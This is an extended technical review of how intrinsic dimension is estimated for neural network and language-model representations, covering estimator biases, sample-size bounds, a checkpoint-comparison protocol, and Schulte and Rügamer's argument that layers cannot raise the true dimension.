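Lexical diversity also differs between genres. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) estimated the ID of the token vectors within single texts. It averaged about 8 for scientific writing, 9 for encyclopaedic text and news, and up to 10.5 for fiction and opinion. The paper concludes that scientific text is simpler for current language models to represent.

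However, scientific texts also repeat their terms more often. The ID rose with lexical diversity, with a correlation of about 0.47 for vectors from the model Gemma, and fell as neighbouring sentences shared more words. Pedashenko and colleagues also found that tokens tend to lie closer to their nearest neighbour when it is another copy of the same token, so repeated words form tight groups here too. Their main estimator measures how the length of the shortest network connecting all the points grows with the number of points. It has no fixed k, so the formula n = N/k does not apply directly.

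One of their experiments separated repetition from other properties of a text. They replaced about a fifth of the letters with similar-looking characters. In one version, they made the same replacements in every copy of a word, so repeated words stayed identical. In the other, they altered each copy separately, which broke up the repetition.

| Model | Original text | Copies altered identically | Copies altered separately |
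|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.69 | 8.90 | 9.47 |
| Qwen | 8.11 | 8.87 | 9.83 |
| RoBERTa | 9.11 | 6.54 | 7.91 |

The damage itself raised the median ID in Gemma and Qwen and lowered it in RoBERTa. But in all three models, the ID was higher when the copies no longer matched, which is good evidence that repetition lowers the ID.

Pedashenko and colleagues also pushed a model's internal features towards a formal or emotional style and observed the expected changes in the text it generated. Lexical diversity could still explain this, since changing the style also changes the vocabulary. When they predicted ID from stylistic features and measures of lexical diversity together, the two most important predictors were measures of diversity.

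Osman and colleagues recommend checking that two datasets are in the same regime before comparing their IDs. Equal sample sizes are not enough, because a language with many inflected forms has more distinct words in the same amount of text, and therefore fewer samples of each. A specialised text may also form tighter clusters than a general one even if their vocabularies are equally diverse, and counting words would not reveal this.

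In a controlled comparison, Baroni and colleagues match each sentence that has joined clauses to one that has nested clauses. Both sentences in a pair end in the same verb, so lexical diversity cannot explain the higher ID of the nested sentences. The final verbs come from a list of 65, so each has about 150 samples among 10,000 sentences. If the verbs form clusters, the estimates are in the local regime, because TwoNN uses only two neighbours. Baroni and colleagues' ambiguous sentences have more varied final words, which they caution may affect the shape of the layer profile. The difference between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences is safer to interpret, because the endings match within each pair.

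Lexical diversity is only one influence on the ID estimate. The way words combine also affected it in Lee and colleagues' experiments with free and restricted sentences.

### Comparing models and checkpoints

Using the same inputs for two models, or for two checkpoints of one model, fixes the number of samples per word but not how tightly the samples cluster. If the clusters loosen during training, an estimate can move from the local to the global regime even though the data and k stay the same. Osman and colleagues examined only finished models, so nobody knows how much this affects the trajectories described earlier. Changing k between checkpoints adds a further risk, because words in the local regime at k = 32 may be in the global regime at k = 128.

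A small group of unusual points can also create a false difference between models. In *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, Quemy (2026) examined embedding tables, which hold the vector a model assigns to each token before using any context. Earlier work had found that the ID of this table grows with model size in the Pythia family. Quemy reproduced this result using the Levina–Bickel estimator with five neighbours, and estimated an ID of 27 for the model with 160 million parameters and 122 for the one with 12 billion.

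The cause was a group of very short vectors near the origin. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two vectors of length ρ in random directions are nearly perpendicular, so they lie about 1.41ρ apart. A vector near the origin is about ρ away from each of them. The nearest neighbours of most tokens are therefore these short vectors, all at almost the same distance. If the second neighbour is only 1 percent farther away than the first, TwoNN's formula gives an ID of about 100.

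When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the vectors, the ID fell to between 9.5 and 17 in all six Pythia models and no longer grew with model size. Removing a random tenth of the vectors from the tables of various models raised the estimates slightly. In the smallest Pythia model, putting back a quarter of the removed vectors was enough to restore the inflated value. Scaling all vectors to the same length gave about the same results as removing the short ones.

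Estimates from larger neighbourhoods were much less sensitive to the short vectors. In GPT-2, Quemy estimated a dimension around each token from how the number of neighbours grows with distance. Removing the short vectors lowered the median from 507 to 41 at small distances, but only changed it from 46 to 57 at large distances, so estimates at several scales would have exposed the problem. Quemy has not yet tested whether these tokens distort the ID in the same way in later layers.

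## How many points and how many random samples does a reliable curve need?

For data with an intrinsic dimension below six, about a thousand points are often enough for TwoNN and Gride. Many network representations seem to have a higher intrinsic dimension, and no realistic sample makes their neighbourhoods small, so extra points mostly move the estimate to a slightly smaller scale. Repeating the estimate on new random samples shows how much it varies by chance, but tests on artificial data of known dimension are needed to show whether it is systematically too high or too low.

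### What an error bar covers

Two ID estimates for the same layer can differ because researchers drew different inputs, or different tokens from the same inputs. They can also differ because one estimate used more inputs, more tokens or larger neighbourhoods than the other, or because the networks came from training runs that started from different random weights.

Published error bars follow no common convention and cover only some of this variation. In the main training plots of *Less is More*, they show the variation across four to six training seeds. The layer profiles in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* show the interquartile range over seven ImageNet categories and three random subsets of 500 images. Lee and colleagues repeated their estimates on five samples of sentences. The confidence interval of a single Gride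 estimate covers only the scatter expected from drawing new points, and only if the Poisson model holds.

Error bars computed across sampling seeds can show whether two particular checkpoints differ, but a claim about a training method needs error bars computed across training seeds.

The number of texts also matters, not just the number of tokens, because tokens from the same text share a context and are not independent. A sample of 60,000 tokens has 30 per text if it comes from 2,000 texts, but fewer than four if it comes from 16,000.

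### More points mean a smaller scale

By the scaling rule of D'Agnolo and colleagues, the size of a neighbourhood depends on the ratio of k to N. If N quadruples and k stays the same, the radius halves in two dimensions and shrinks by 13 percent in ten. Two curves at the same k but different N are therefore measured at different distances. A Gride estimate with ranks (32, 64) on 10,000 points should be compared with one that uses ranks (8, 16) on 2,500 points.

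A change in the estimate after adding points may therefore reflect only the smaller scale, so it doesn't prove that the first sample was too small.

Binnie and colleagues tested many estimators on benchmark shapes with 625, 1,250, 2,500 and 5,000 points. For shapes with fewer than six dimensions, TwoNN and Gride were often accurate with 625 or 1,250 points, while MLE and local PCA needed 2,500 to 5,000 for similar accuracy. The comparison covers only low dimensions because most estimators perform poorly even in moderately high ones.

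The best possible estimator's worst-case probability of choosing the wrong dimension falls exponentially as N grows, according to a result by Kim and colleagues summarised in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. But the result assumes noiseless data that lie exactly on a well-behaved surface. It also gives only the rate of the decline, so we can't use it to determine whether 10,000 points are enough for 20 dimensions.

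### Sensitivity tests on a language model

In an appendix, *Less is More* tests how the mean local ID depends on the sample, using the last layer of RoBERTa before fine-tuning. The researchers varied the number of texts from 2,000 to 16,000, with five sampling seeds for each size. They kept the neighbourhood size at 128 and the number of tokens at 60,000, although 2,000 texts may not contain that many tokens. The mean ID settled as the number of texts grew, and it was similar for the training, validation and test parts of the same dataset. The researchers therefore used 7,000 or 10,000 texts in their language experiments.

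The samples drawn with the five seeds overlap, which makes the estimates look more stable than they would be on new text. The validation and test parts of MultiWOZ each contain fewer than 15,000 texts, so two random samples of 7,000 share almost half their texts. At the largest sizes, all five samples must contain nearly the same texts.

To test the number of tokens, the researchers fixed 10,000 texts and increased the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, again with five seeds. They averaged the local IDs of the same first 10,000 tokens each time, so only the density of the points around them changed. The mean soon levelled off and varied little between seeds. In seven dimensions, roughly the typical local ID here, ten times as many points shorten the distance to the nearest neighbour by 28 percent, so the estimate was also stable under a modest change of scale.

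Larger neighbourhoods also left the mean fairly stable, but the local estimates varied less from token to token. Sampling error alone would produce this decrease, because it falls from about 18 percent of the estimate with 32 independent ratios to about 9 percent with 128. Running the procedure on an artificial point cloud of constant dimension would show how much of the spread reflects real differences in dimension.

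The last test added Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the vectors. At standard deviations up to 0.004, the mean local ID stayed relatively stable and varied less than a single TwoNN estimate for the whole cloud. At 0.01, the estimates shifted by more than one dimension.

Noise of 0.01 sounds negligible, but it adds up over RoBERTa's 768 coordinates. It moves each vector by about 0.28, and two noisy copies of the same vector end up about 0.39 apart. Whether this is a lot depends on how far apart neighbouring vectors are. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* therefore sets the noise in each coordinate to

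σ = η · r₁₀ / √(2D)

Here r₁₀ is the median distance to the tenth neighbour, D is the ambient dimension and η is the chosen noise level. At η = 1, two noisy copies of a point would typically be as far apart as a point and its tenth neighbour. These units make noise tests on different layers easier to compare.

### Artificial data on which estimators fail

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested several estimators before interpreting their results for a small network. Each test used 500 points from a sphere of one to eight dimensions, placed in a 32-dimensional space with noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN's estimates were roughly 2 to 18 times too high. For the one-dimensional sphere, a circle, it gave 18.7. The average error exceeded the 50 percent limit Adly had set in advance, so Adly drew no conclusions from the network's IDs.

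Adly attributes the failure to the small sample, the curvature and the large number of coordinates, but the noise alone may explain it. If the circle has a radius of one and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in each coordinate, neighbours along the circle are about 0.013 apart, while noise separates two points by about 0.4. TwoNN then mostly measures the 32-dimensional noise, and adding points would make the estimate worse. Larger neighbourhoods could help only a little, because the circle's diameter is only five times the distance due to noise.

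TwoNN can also fail without any noise. *IdEst* places up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, a one-dimensional curve. Each interior point has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Only the two end points, whose second neighbour is about twice as far away as the first, add to the sum of logarithms. TwoNN's formula therefore gives a dimension of about N/(2 log 2) for N points, which is about 144 for 200 points and grows with N. The Levina–Bickel MLE formula also overestimates the dimension. With ten neighbours, it gives about 1.4 for evenly spaced points on a line, however many there are.

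*IdEst* instead uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. For random points in d dimensions, the length of this tree grows in proportion to N^((d−1)/d). If m is the slope of log length against log N, the estimate is

d̂ = 1 / (1 − m)

On the helix, the tree follows the curve, so its length levels off, the slope approaches zero and the estimate approaches one.

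Representations are unlikely to be spaced as regularly as this, but *IdEst* argues that self-supervised training also makes vectors depend on each other, which violates the assumptions of TwoNN and MLE. Binnie and colleagues found that an estimator equivalent to the tree-based one tends to overestimate the dimension of noisy data. They also point out that, for another estimator with the same slope formula, small errors in the slope have large effects in high dimensions. In 20 dimensions the slope should be 0.95, and a slope of 0.96 gives an estimate of 25.

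### Two calibrations of the same layer

DANCo compares the distances and angles in a sample with those in artificial samples. It corrects for small sample size by giving the artificial samples the same number of points as the real one. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* tested DANCo on 24 artificial shapes, with 20 samples of each. DANCo's average error was 6.3 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for TwoNN. DANCo's individual estimates were off by more than 10 percent in 14 percent of cases, compared with 44 percent for TwoNN.

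The same study applied two variants of this method to four convolutional image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Both variants match the distances to the 5th and 10th neighbours and the spread of the angles between neighbours, but only one also matches the average angle. At the layer where the ID peaked, that variant gave an ID of 17 to 37, depending on the network, while the other gave 115 to 248 for the same vectors. Their estimates converged towards the output. The variant that ignores the average angle produced a rise and fall across the layers, as did TwoNN and MLE, so the shape of the profile is much better established than the height of its peak.

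A simulation shows how such a gap can arise. The researchers drew points from a 70-dimensional Gaussian cloud and multiplied each one by its own random factor, which changes the vectors' lengths but not the dimension. The original DANCo, which matches the average angle, estimated 22.8, while ignoring the average angle gave 66.7. Dividing out the random factors raised the original method's estimate to 71.9. In the image classifiers, the average angles also lay outside the range of the simulated references. This favours the higher estimates, although the true dimensions are unknown.

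The estimate of 22.8 was wrong, even though its standard deviation over 30 random samples was only 1.8. More random samples would have produced similar estimates without revealing the error.

### Bounds on the dimension that N points can reveal

Researchers studying chaotic systems faced the sample-size problem decades ago. *Intrinsic limits on dimension calculations* (Smith, 1988) derives a minimum number of points from the fact that the edges of the data distort large distances and the gaps between points rule out small ones. The best-known bound comes from *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems* (Eckmann and Ruelle, 1992).

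Their bound applies to the correlation integral, which counts close pairs of points. N points form about N²/2 pairs, and in d dimensions a fraction ρ^d of them should lie within ρ times the cloud's diameter. The slope can't be measured at that distance unless it contains some pairs, so N²ρ^d must be greater than about one. The highest dimension that N points can reveal is therefore

d_max = 2 log N / log(1/ρ)

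With ρ = 0.1, *Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) gives limits of 5.4 for 500 points, 6 for 1,000, 8 for 10,000 and 10 for 100,000. Raising ρ to 0.5, so that distances of half the diameter still count as small, raises the limit for 10,000 points from 8 to about 27.

*Estimating fractal dimensions* also tested the bound on a simulated chaotic system with a dimension of about 6.9, known from its equations. With 500 points, the confidence interval for the estimate was 5.57 to 5.94, slightly above the bound's limit of 5.4. With 10,000 points, the interval was 5.51 to 7.46, which includes the true value.

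Other rules require more data. Tsonis and colleagues put the minimum at about 10^(2 + 0.4d) points for dimension d, or some 63,000 when d is seven, which *Estimating fractal dimensions* calls too high given this result. In *An Amendment to the Fundamental Limits on Dimension Calculations*, Hong and Hong (1994) put the minimum at √2 · (√27.5)^d points.

| Dimension | Eckmann and Ruelle, ρ = 0.1 | Tsonis and colleagues | Hong and Hong |
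|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 points | 10,000 | 5,600 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1 million | 22 million |
| 20 | 10 billion | 10 billion | 350 trillion |

These rules apply to estimators that fit the slope of the correlation integral, such as the one Du and Tanaka-Ishii used. Even for these estimators, Binnie and colleagues object that the volume of a ball of radius r does not generally grow as r^d up to the diameter of the data.

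The bound does not limit the estimates from TwoNN, Gride or MLE, which compare the distances between neighbours however long these are. Gride estimated 34 dimensions for 32,000 points in Doimo's 50-dimensional cube, although the bound for that sample with ρ = 0.1 is about 9. But by the scaling rule, the nearest of 10,000 points is within a tenth of the distance to the farthest only in four dimensions or fewer. In higher dimensions, these estimators calculate their results from long distances.

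### A protocol for one layer and two checkpoints

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether the ID of one layer of a language model fell between two checkpoints.

1. Draw 50,000 passages, ideally with varied final words so that repeated words do not form clusters, and divide them at random into five separate samples of 10,000. Run both checkpoints on all of them and save the last token's vector. If two passages in a sample have identical vectors at either checkpoint, remove one of them from both clouds.

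2. Estimate the ID with Gride at ranks (1, 2), (2, 4) and so on up to (256, 512), using the same ranks for both checkpoints. The neighbourhoods then hold from 0.02 to 5 percent of each cloud. Record the median distances to these neighbours as well, because training may have changed them.

3. Subtract the two estimates within each sample, then average the differences. The table shows invented results for one scale.

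| Sample | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Fall in ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 1.0 |

The average fall is 0.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±0.12. If the researcher had used different passages for each checkpoint and found the same ten estimates, the interval would be ±0.44. Using the same passages narrows the interval because a sample with an unusually high ID at one checkpoint tends to have a high ID at the other. *Less is More* also uses identical samples to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

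Five samples are enough for a difference as consistent as this one, but they give only a rough idea of the variation, since the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. If the differences vary more, ten samples would narrow the interval from ±1.24 to ±0.72 standard deviations. The extra computation is modest, because ten clouds of 10,000 points have fewer than half as many pairs as one cloud of 50,000. The researcher should choose the main scale in advance, since picking the one with the largest difference afterwards would exaggerate the fall.

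4. Repeat the estimates on a random quarter of each sample and compare them at the same k/N, for example ranks (8, 16) with the original (32, 64). If the two curves disagree by more than their random error, the result depends on the sample size itself and not just on the scale.

5. Run the same procedure on artificial clouds with the same number of points and coordinates as the real ones. These should include dimensions near and well above the estimates, several noise levels relative to the neighbour distances, and vectors of unequal length. In this example, the most useful check is whether the procedure can tell 13 dimensions from 14. If a 20-dimensional cloud also gives an estimate of 14, the researcher can't claim that the layer has 14 dimensions. Like Adly, the researcher should decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable.

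The control should not be used as a correction factor. Binnie and colleagues found that the correlation integral is accurate on the set of rotations of n-dimensional space, so a correction derived from shapes whose dimension it underestimates would make it less accurate on that set.

6. To make a claim about training in general, repeat the comparison on several training runs. Average the samples within each run and count each run as one observation. Show the runs separately too, because a sudden drop that comes at a different step in each run, as in grokking, looks gradual in the average.

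The published result should include:

- the layer, the token position, the ambient dimension, and the number of points left after removing duplicates
- the estimator, the neighbour ranks, k/N and the median neighbour distances at both checkpoints
- the full scale curve for every sample, and the paired differences with their confidence intervals
- the number of sampling seeds and training seeds, and which of them the error bars cover
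- the estimates for the artificial clouds, including any that were wrong

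## Do the estimators measure the dimension of representations at all?

In May 2026, Schulte and Rügamer argued at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics, that the estimators do not measure the dimension of representations. They prove that the true intrinsic dimension (ID) of a network's representations cannot rise from one layer to the next, although almost every published layer profile rises somewhere. The estimates therefore cannot track the true ID, even with a constant error. The proof holds for image classifiers, but it concerns distances far smaller than any sample can resolve, and it does not cover the last-token vectors that many language-model studies use.

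### Why a layer cannot add dimensions

A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that f never makes the distance between two points more than L times as long:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

Doubling every coordinate satisfies this with L = 2. The square root fails near zero because it maps 0.0001 to 0.01, a hundred times as far from zero, and this factor grows without limit as the input approaches zero. Convolutions and other linear layers, the usual activation functions, pooling, residual additions and normalisation are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them.

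The proof follows a small ball of radius ρ around a point x. The layer sends everything in this ball to within Lρ of f(x), so the ball of radius Lρ around f(x) contains at least as much of the data. Write μ for the distribution of the data before the layer and ν for the distribution after it. We take logarithms of both masses and divide by log(Lρ), which is negative for small ρ and so reverses the inequality:

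log ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L)

As ρ shrinks, log ρ goes to minus infinity and the fixed term log L becomes negligible. The left side then gives the pointwise dimension after the layer, and the right side gives the dimension before it. So a layer cannot raise the dimension, though it can lower it, for example by flattening a sheet onto a line.

Schulte and Rügamer extend this result to data on several separate surfaces, such as one for each category of image. The pointwise dimension depends only on a point's immediate surroundings, so the result holds on each surface. When they estimated the ID of single ImageNet categories in several image classifiers, the estimates still rose, so mixing categories cannot explain the conflict.

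Researchers already knew that the estimates are too low in high dimensions, but they assumed comparisons between layers were still valid. Schulte and Rügamer measured the error with 5,000 points spread evenly through balls of known dimension, using 20 samples for each dimension. TwoNN and MLE underestimated the dimension by drastically more as the true dimension increased. If the error depended only on the dimension, a layer with a higher ID could still get a higher estimate. But the theorem implies that the estimates rise where the true ID stays level or falls, so the error must also depend on the shape of the point cloud.

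The estimates can nevertheless be valid lower bounds. If the true ID is 100 at three successive layers, estimates of 20, 60 and 15 are all below it. By the theorem, if one layer has at least 60 dimensions, so do all the layers before it. If the peak estimates above 100 that Ansuini and colleagues found are lower bounds, then the photographs themselves have at least 100 dimensions.

### Why text has dimension zero

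For language models, Schulte and Rügamer have a simpler argument. A model has a finite vocabulary and every prompt has a finite length, so one could list all possible prompts. Each prompt produces one vector per position at each layer, so one could list the possible vectors too. Each vector that occurs has some positive probability c. Every ball around it has mass at least c, so the ratio in the definition of pointwise dimension is at most log c / log r, which goes to zero as the radius r shrinks. The true ID is therefore zero at every layer.

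They do not apply this to images, because light varies continuously and they regard the rounding of pixel values as a technical limit of the recording. Words, in contrast, are discrete by nature. The distinction between photographs and text is reasonable, but in both cases the network receives one of finitely many possible inputs.

The argument is correct, but it hardly affects what an estimator can detect. The fractions between 0 and 1 also form a list and have dimension zero, yet a random sample of finely spaced fractions looks just like a sample from a continuous line. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens, and a sample of 10,000 passages cannot reveal the gaps between their vectors. A dimension that is zero for every layer of every language model is also useless for comparing layers. Anyone who reports an ID of 20 for text must therefore mean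 either the dimension at some finite scale or the dimension of a continuous region that the vectors seem to fill.

### What makes the estimates rise

Schulte and Rügamer also investigated what affects the estimates. They ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B and saved the last token's vector at each layer. They applied Gride to these vectors at six scales, from ranks (1, 2) to (32, 64). The estimated ID rose in the early layers of all three models.

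The distances to near and far neighbours both grew with depth, and in the early layers they grew by similar amounts. If every point's two nearest neighbours were at distances 10 and 11, a ratio of 1.10, TwoNN would estimate a dimension of 10.5. Adding 10 to both distances would lower the ratio to 21/20, or 1.05, and raise the estimate to 20.5. In later layers, the distances to the farther neighbours grew slightly faster, so the ratios increased and the estimates fell a little.

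This explains how the formula produces a rise, but it does not show that the rise is spurious. We expect neighbours in a high-dimensional cloud to be at nearly equal distances. If a layer stretches the cloud along many directions in which it hardly varied before, it adds a similar amount to most distances, and the estimate should go up. Schulte and Rügamer considered several possibilities for what happens to the cloud when the distances change in this way.

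The number of coordinates cannot be the cause of the rise in these language models, because it is 4,096 at every layer. In a test on artificial data with a true dimension of 50, adding coordinates hardly changed the estimates. The angles between vectors do not explain the rise either. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia.

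The vectors' lengths were a better match, growing through the hidden layers in much the same way as the neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer think this expansion drives the distances and thus the estimates. However, length alone doesn't explain the estimates, because multiplying every vector by the same number leaves all the distance ratios unchanged. In the convolutional image classifiers they tested, the vectors tended to get shorter with depth, but the estimated ID still rose in the early layers. The estimates depend on whether some directions expand more than others.

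To examine this, they used the von Neumann entropy of the eigenvalue spectrum, or spectral entropy. After centring the cloud, we find the variance λ along each principal component and divide it by the total variance to get a share p. The spectral entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

It is low when a few directions have most of the variance and high when many directions share it. Its exponential, e^S, is an effective number of directions. For two directions, e^S equals 2 if they share the variance equally and about 1.36 if the second has a tenth of the variance of the first.

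In all three language models, the spectral entropy rose and fell at nearly the same layers as the estimated ID. The two curves also resembled each other in convolutional image classifiers and vision transformers. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the ID estimates reflect how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. Their evidence is that the curves look alike, which does not show that both measures reflect the same property.

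### A strip that stays two-dimensional

The theorem and the rising estimates can both be right, because they concern different distances. For example, suppose points are spread evenly over a flat strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide, and a layer stretches the strip's width a thousandfold, making it a square. The stretching is Lipschitz with L = 1,000, and the shape is two-dimensional before and after.

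At a distance of 0.05, however, the strip looks like a line. A ball of radius 0.05 around a point near the middle covers the full width and contains about 10 percent of the data, and a ball of radius 0.1 contains about 20 percent. Doubling the radius doubles the amount of data, so the dimension at this scale is 1. After the stretching, balls of the same two radii contain about 0.8 and 3.1 percent of the data. Doubling the radius now quadruples the amount, so the dimension is 2.

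The difference comes from log L, which is negligible only as ρ approaches zero. At ρ = 0.05, log ρ is about −3.0, while log L is 6.9, more than twice as large in absolute terms. For log L to be only 1 percent of log ρ in absolute terms, ρ would have to be about 10⁻³⁰⁰. At measurable distances, the theorem therefore hardly limits how much an estimate can rise.

More data would solve the problem for the strip. With 25,000 points, the nearest neighbours would be about 0.0001 apart, a tenth of the strip's width. A scale curve would then start at 2 and fall to 1 as the neighbourhoods grew, revealing the second direction before the stretching. In a high-dimensional cloud, no realistic sample is large enough to bring neighbours that close, so thin directions can stay hidden at every available scale.

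Ansuini and colleagues added random brightness to pictures of digits, which had a similar effect in a real network. The rise in ID reflected a real change in geometry at the measured scale, but the true number of dimensions did not increase.

Schulte and Rügamer propose that a reliable estimator should at least never give rising values from layer to layer in a Lipschitz network. The strip shows why we can't expect this of any method that works from a finite sample. If we draw 100 points from the strip, they are about 0.01 apart along its length, which is ten times its width. They look almost exactly like points on a line, so an estimator that returned 2 here would also return 2 for many true lines.

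### Why the theorem does not cover last-token vectors

The theorem assumes that each cloud is a function of the one before it. This holds for an image classifier if the researcher records each layer's complete output, but not for a transformer if the researcher keeps only the last token's vector, because attention also brings in information from earlier positions. Two prompts can have identical last-token vectors at one layer and different ones at the next, so no function of the last-token vector alone, Lipschitz or not, maps the first cloud to the second.

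For example, suppose a sequence has two positions, where the first holds a number a and the last holds a number b that varies independently of a. The last position's cloud is then one-dimensional. If attention copies a into an unused coordinate of the last position, that position's cloud becomes two-dimensional. The cloud for both positions together is two-dimensional before and after the copy, as the theorem requires.

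The theorem still puts an upper limit on the true ID of the last-token cloud. Keeping only the last position is a Lipschitz operation, so the cloud's ID cannot exceed that of the complete set of vectors at the same layer or any earlier one. Within that limit, it can rise with depth.

In their appendix, Schulte and Rügamer address a different problem, that standard attention is not Lipschitz over unbounded inputs. It is Lipschitz over any bounded set of inputs, so they restrict the theorem to such sets. The restricted theorem covers complete sequences but not last-token estimates, which discard the other positions. For text, their other argument covers those estimates, since an ID of zero at every layer cannot rise. The conflict between theory and last-token estimates therefore depends on treating text as strictly zero-dimensional, not on the Lipschitz theorem.

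That argument is not available for vision transformers, because they treat images as continuous. The experiments on these models use the class token, an extra vector that collects information about the image for the final prediction. Before the first layer, this vector is the same for every image, so its cloud is a single point with an ID of zero. Once the vector varies continuously with the image, its true ID must rise. A similar gap affects the averaged vectors in the studies of ESM-2 and Image GPT, because the average at one layer does not determine the average at the next.

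The appendix also lists discontinuous operations, which are not Lipschitz, such as the routing in mixture-of-experts models. This exception probably matters less, because routing divides the inputs into finitely many groups, and the layer is Lipschitz within each group for bounded inputs. Cutting a cloud into finitely many pieces and moving them apart does not add dimensions.

### Would spectral entropy serve as well?

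Spectral entropy is practical because it needs no neighbourhood size, has a clear meaning, and can rise without contradicting any theorem. But like PCA, it measures only how the point cloud spreads along straight lines. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* points out that the participation ratio, another such measure, can greatly overestimate the dimension of a strongly curved cloud.

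Four simple shapes show how the quantities differ. The circle and the disc have a radius of 1.

| Evenly filled shape | True dimension | Dimension at distance 0.05 | Effective directions (e^S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip, 1 by 0.001 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The same strip after stretching | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Circle (outline only) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Disc | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Spectral entropy and the estimated ID agree on the strip, where only the relative sizes of the directions change, but disagree on the circle because it is curved. If the early layers of a network mainly enlarge directions that were small, both measures will rise together, as Schulte and Rügamer found.

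Estimated ID and spectral entropy are not interchangeable in real networks. Ansuini and colleagues compared a layer of VGG-16 with Gaussian data that had the same eigenvalues. The two datasets therefore had the same spectral entropy, but the layer's estimated ID was much lower, so spectral entropy could not have detected whatever lowered it.

Linear dimension and ID also moved in opposite directions when Lee and colleagues shuffled the words of sentences. Spectral entropy might have behaved differently, because it depends less on the small components than their linear measure does. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, points out more generally that intrinsic dimension, covariance rank and effective rank (based on spectral entropy) measure different properties and need not agree.

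### A different kind of entropy

Pedashenko and colleagues conclude that ID is essentially uncorrelated with the entropy of the model's predictions, which is high when the model gives many next tokens a substantial probability and low when it gives nearly all the probability to one. The curve that matches the ID curve shows a different entropy, so the two findings need not conflict. The researchers compared the ID of each text's token vectors with the model's prediction loss, which is closely related to the entropy of its predictions. The correlation was clear before they divided the loss by the length of the text, but weak afterwards. Some dependence remained among texts with a very low ID.

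They also give examples in which the predictions change while the geometry stays the same. If we multiply all the vectors in the last layer by a large number, the model becomes almost certain of its predictions, but the ID does not change. Spectral entropy does not change either, because it uses only each direction's share of the variance. The example therefore shows that prediction entropy can change while ID stays the same, but it does not show this for spectral entropy, and it is not evidence against Schulte and Rügamer.

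An appendix to the same paper compares ID with measures based on the spectrum. In Gemma and Qwen, texts whose vectors varied mostly along one direction had a much lower ID, as Schulte and Rügamer would expect. Pedashenko and colleagues still warn against replacing ID with a linear measure. ID correlated most strongly with the share of variance in the first k components when k was about 60, while the IDs were around 10. They infer that the vectors lie on a strongly curved surface that needs 60 to 100 flat dimensions to contain it. This evidence is indirect, because the k at which a correlation across texts peaks need not be the linear dimension of any one text. TwoNN, which uses the smallest neighbourhoods, had the weakest correlation with the spectrum.

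### What a finite-scale estimate can claim

An ID estimate can have a definite meaning at a finite radius. When Vallisa and colleagues use ABIDE, an ID of 10 means that halving a ball's radius leaves about one in 1,000 of its points inside, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This describes how the data are arranged at that distance, whether or not the same arrangement continues at smaller distances.

Osman and colleagues cite Schulte and Rügamer's objection and interpret their own estimates this way. They regard the dimension among uses of one word and the dimension among different words as two meaningful quantities at different scales. On this view, a rise from 10 to 20 between two layers means that more directions vary noticeably at the distances examined, not that the network has created ten new degrees of freedom.

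This also changes what "expansion" can mean. Recanatesi and colleagues associate a rising ID with new features. These may be new in that a small network or a simple classifier can now use them easily, but a layer without randomness cannot add information about the input. Associations between ID and other measurements do not depend on the strict definition of dimension. Baroni and colleagues call ID a useful marker of linguistic complexity, and their comparisons of layers and sentences require only a consistent finite-scale measure.

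Without the limit, however, an estimate can depend on the coordinates we use. Karasan argues that a measurement counts as a property of a model's function only if it stays the same when we rewrite the model without changing its outputs. For instance, we can rotate the hidden vectors of a language model and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate. Karasan tested a common way of choosing the number of principal components, which compares the data's eigenvalues with those of a copy in which each coordinate's values are shuffled separately. In one control experiment, the chosen number changed in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, although the eigenvalues of the data stayed the same. Rotations preserve all distances, so TwoNN, Gride and spectral entropy pass this test.

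The estimators can fail this test in networks that use the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If we multiply one unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, the network's outputs stay the same, but the cloud becomes 1,000 times as wide along that unit's coordinate, like the strip. This can change the finite-scale ID and the spectral entropy, but not the true ID. In VGG-16 and similar classifiers, the height of a layer profile therefore depends partly on how the weights happen to be scaled. Independently trained networks still produce similar profiles, which suggests that training tends to reach similar scalings, but nobody has measured how much of the profile depends on them.
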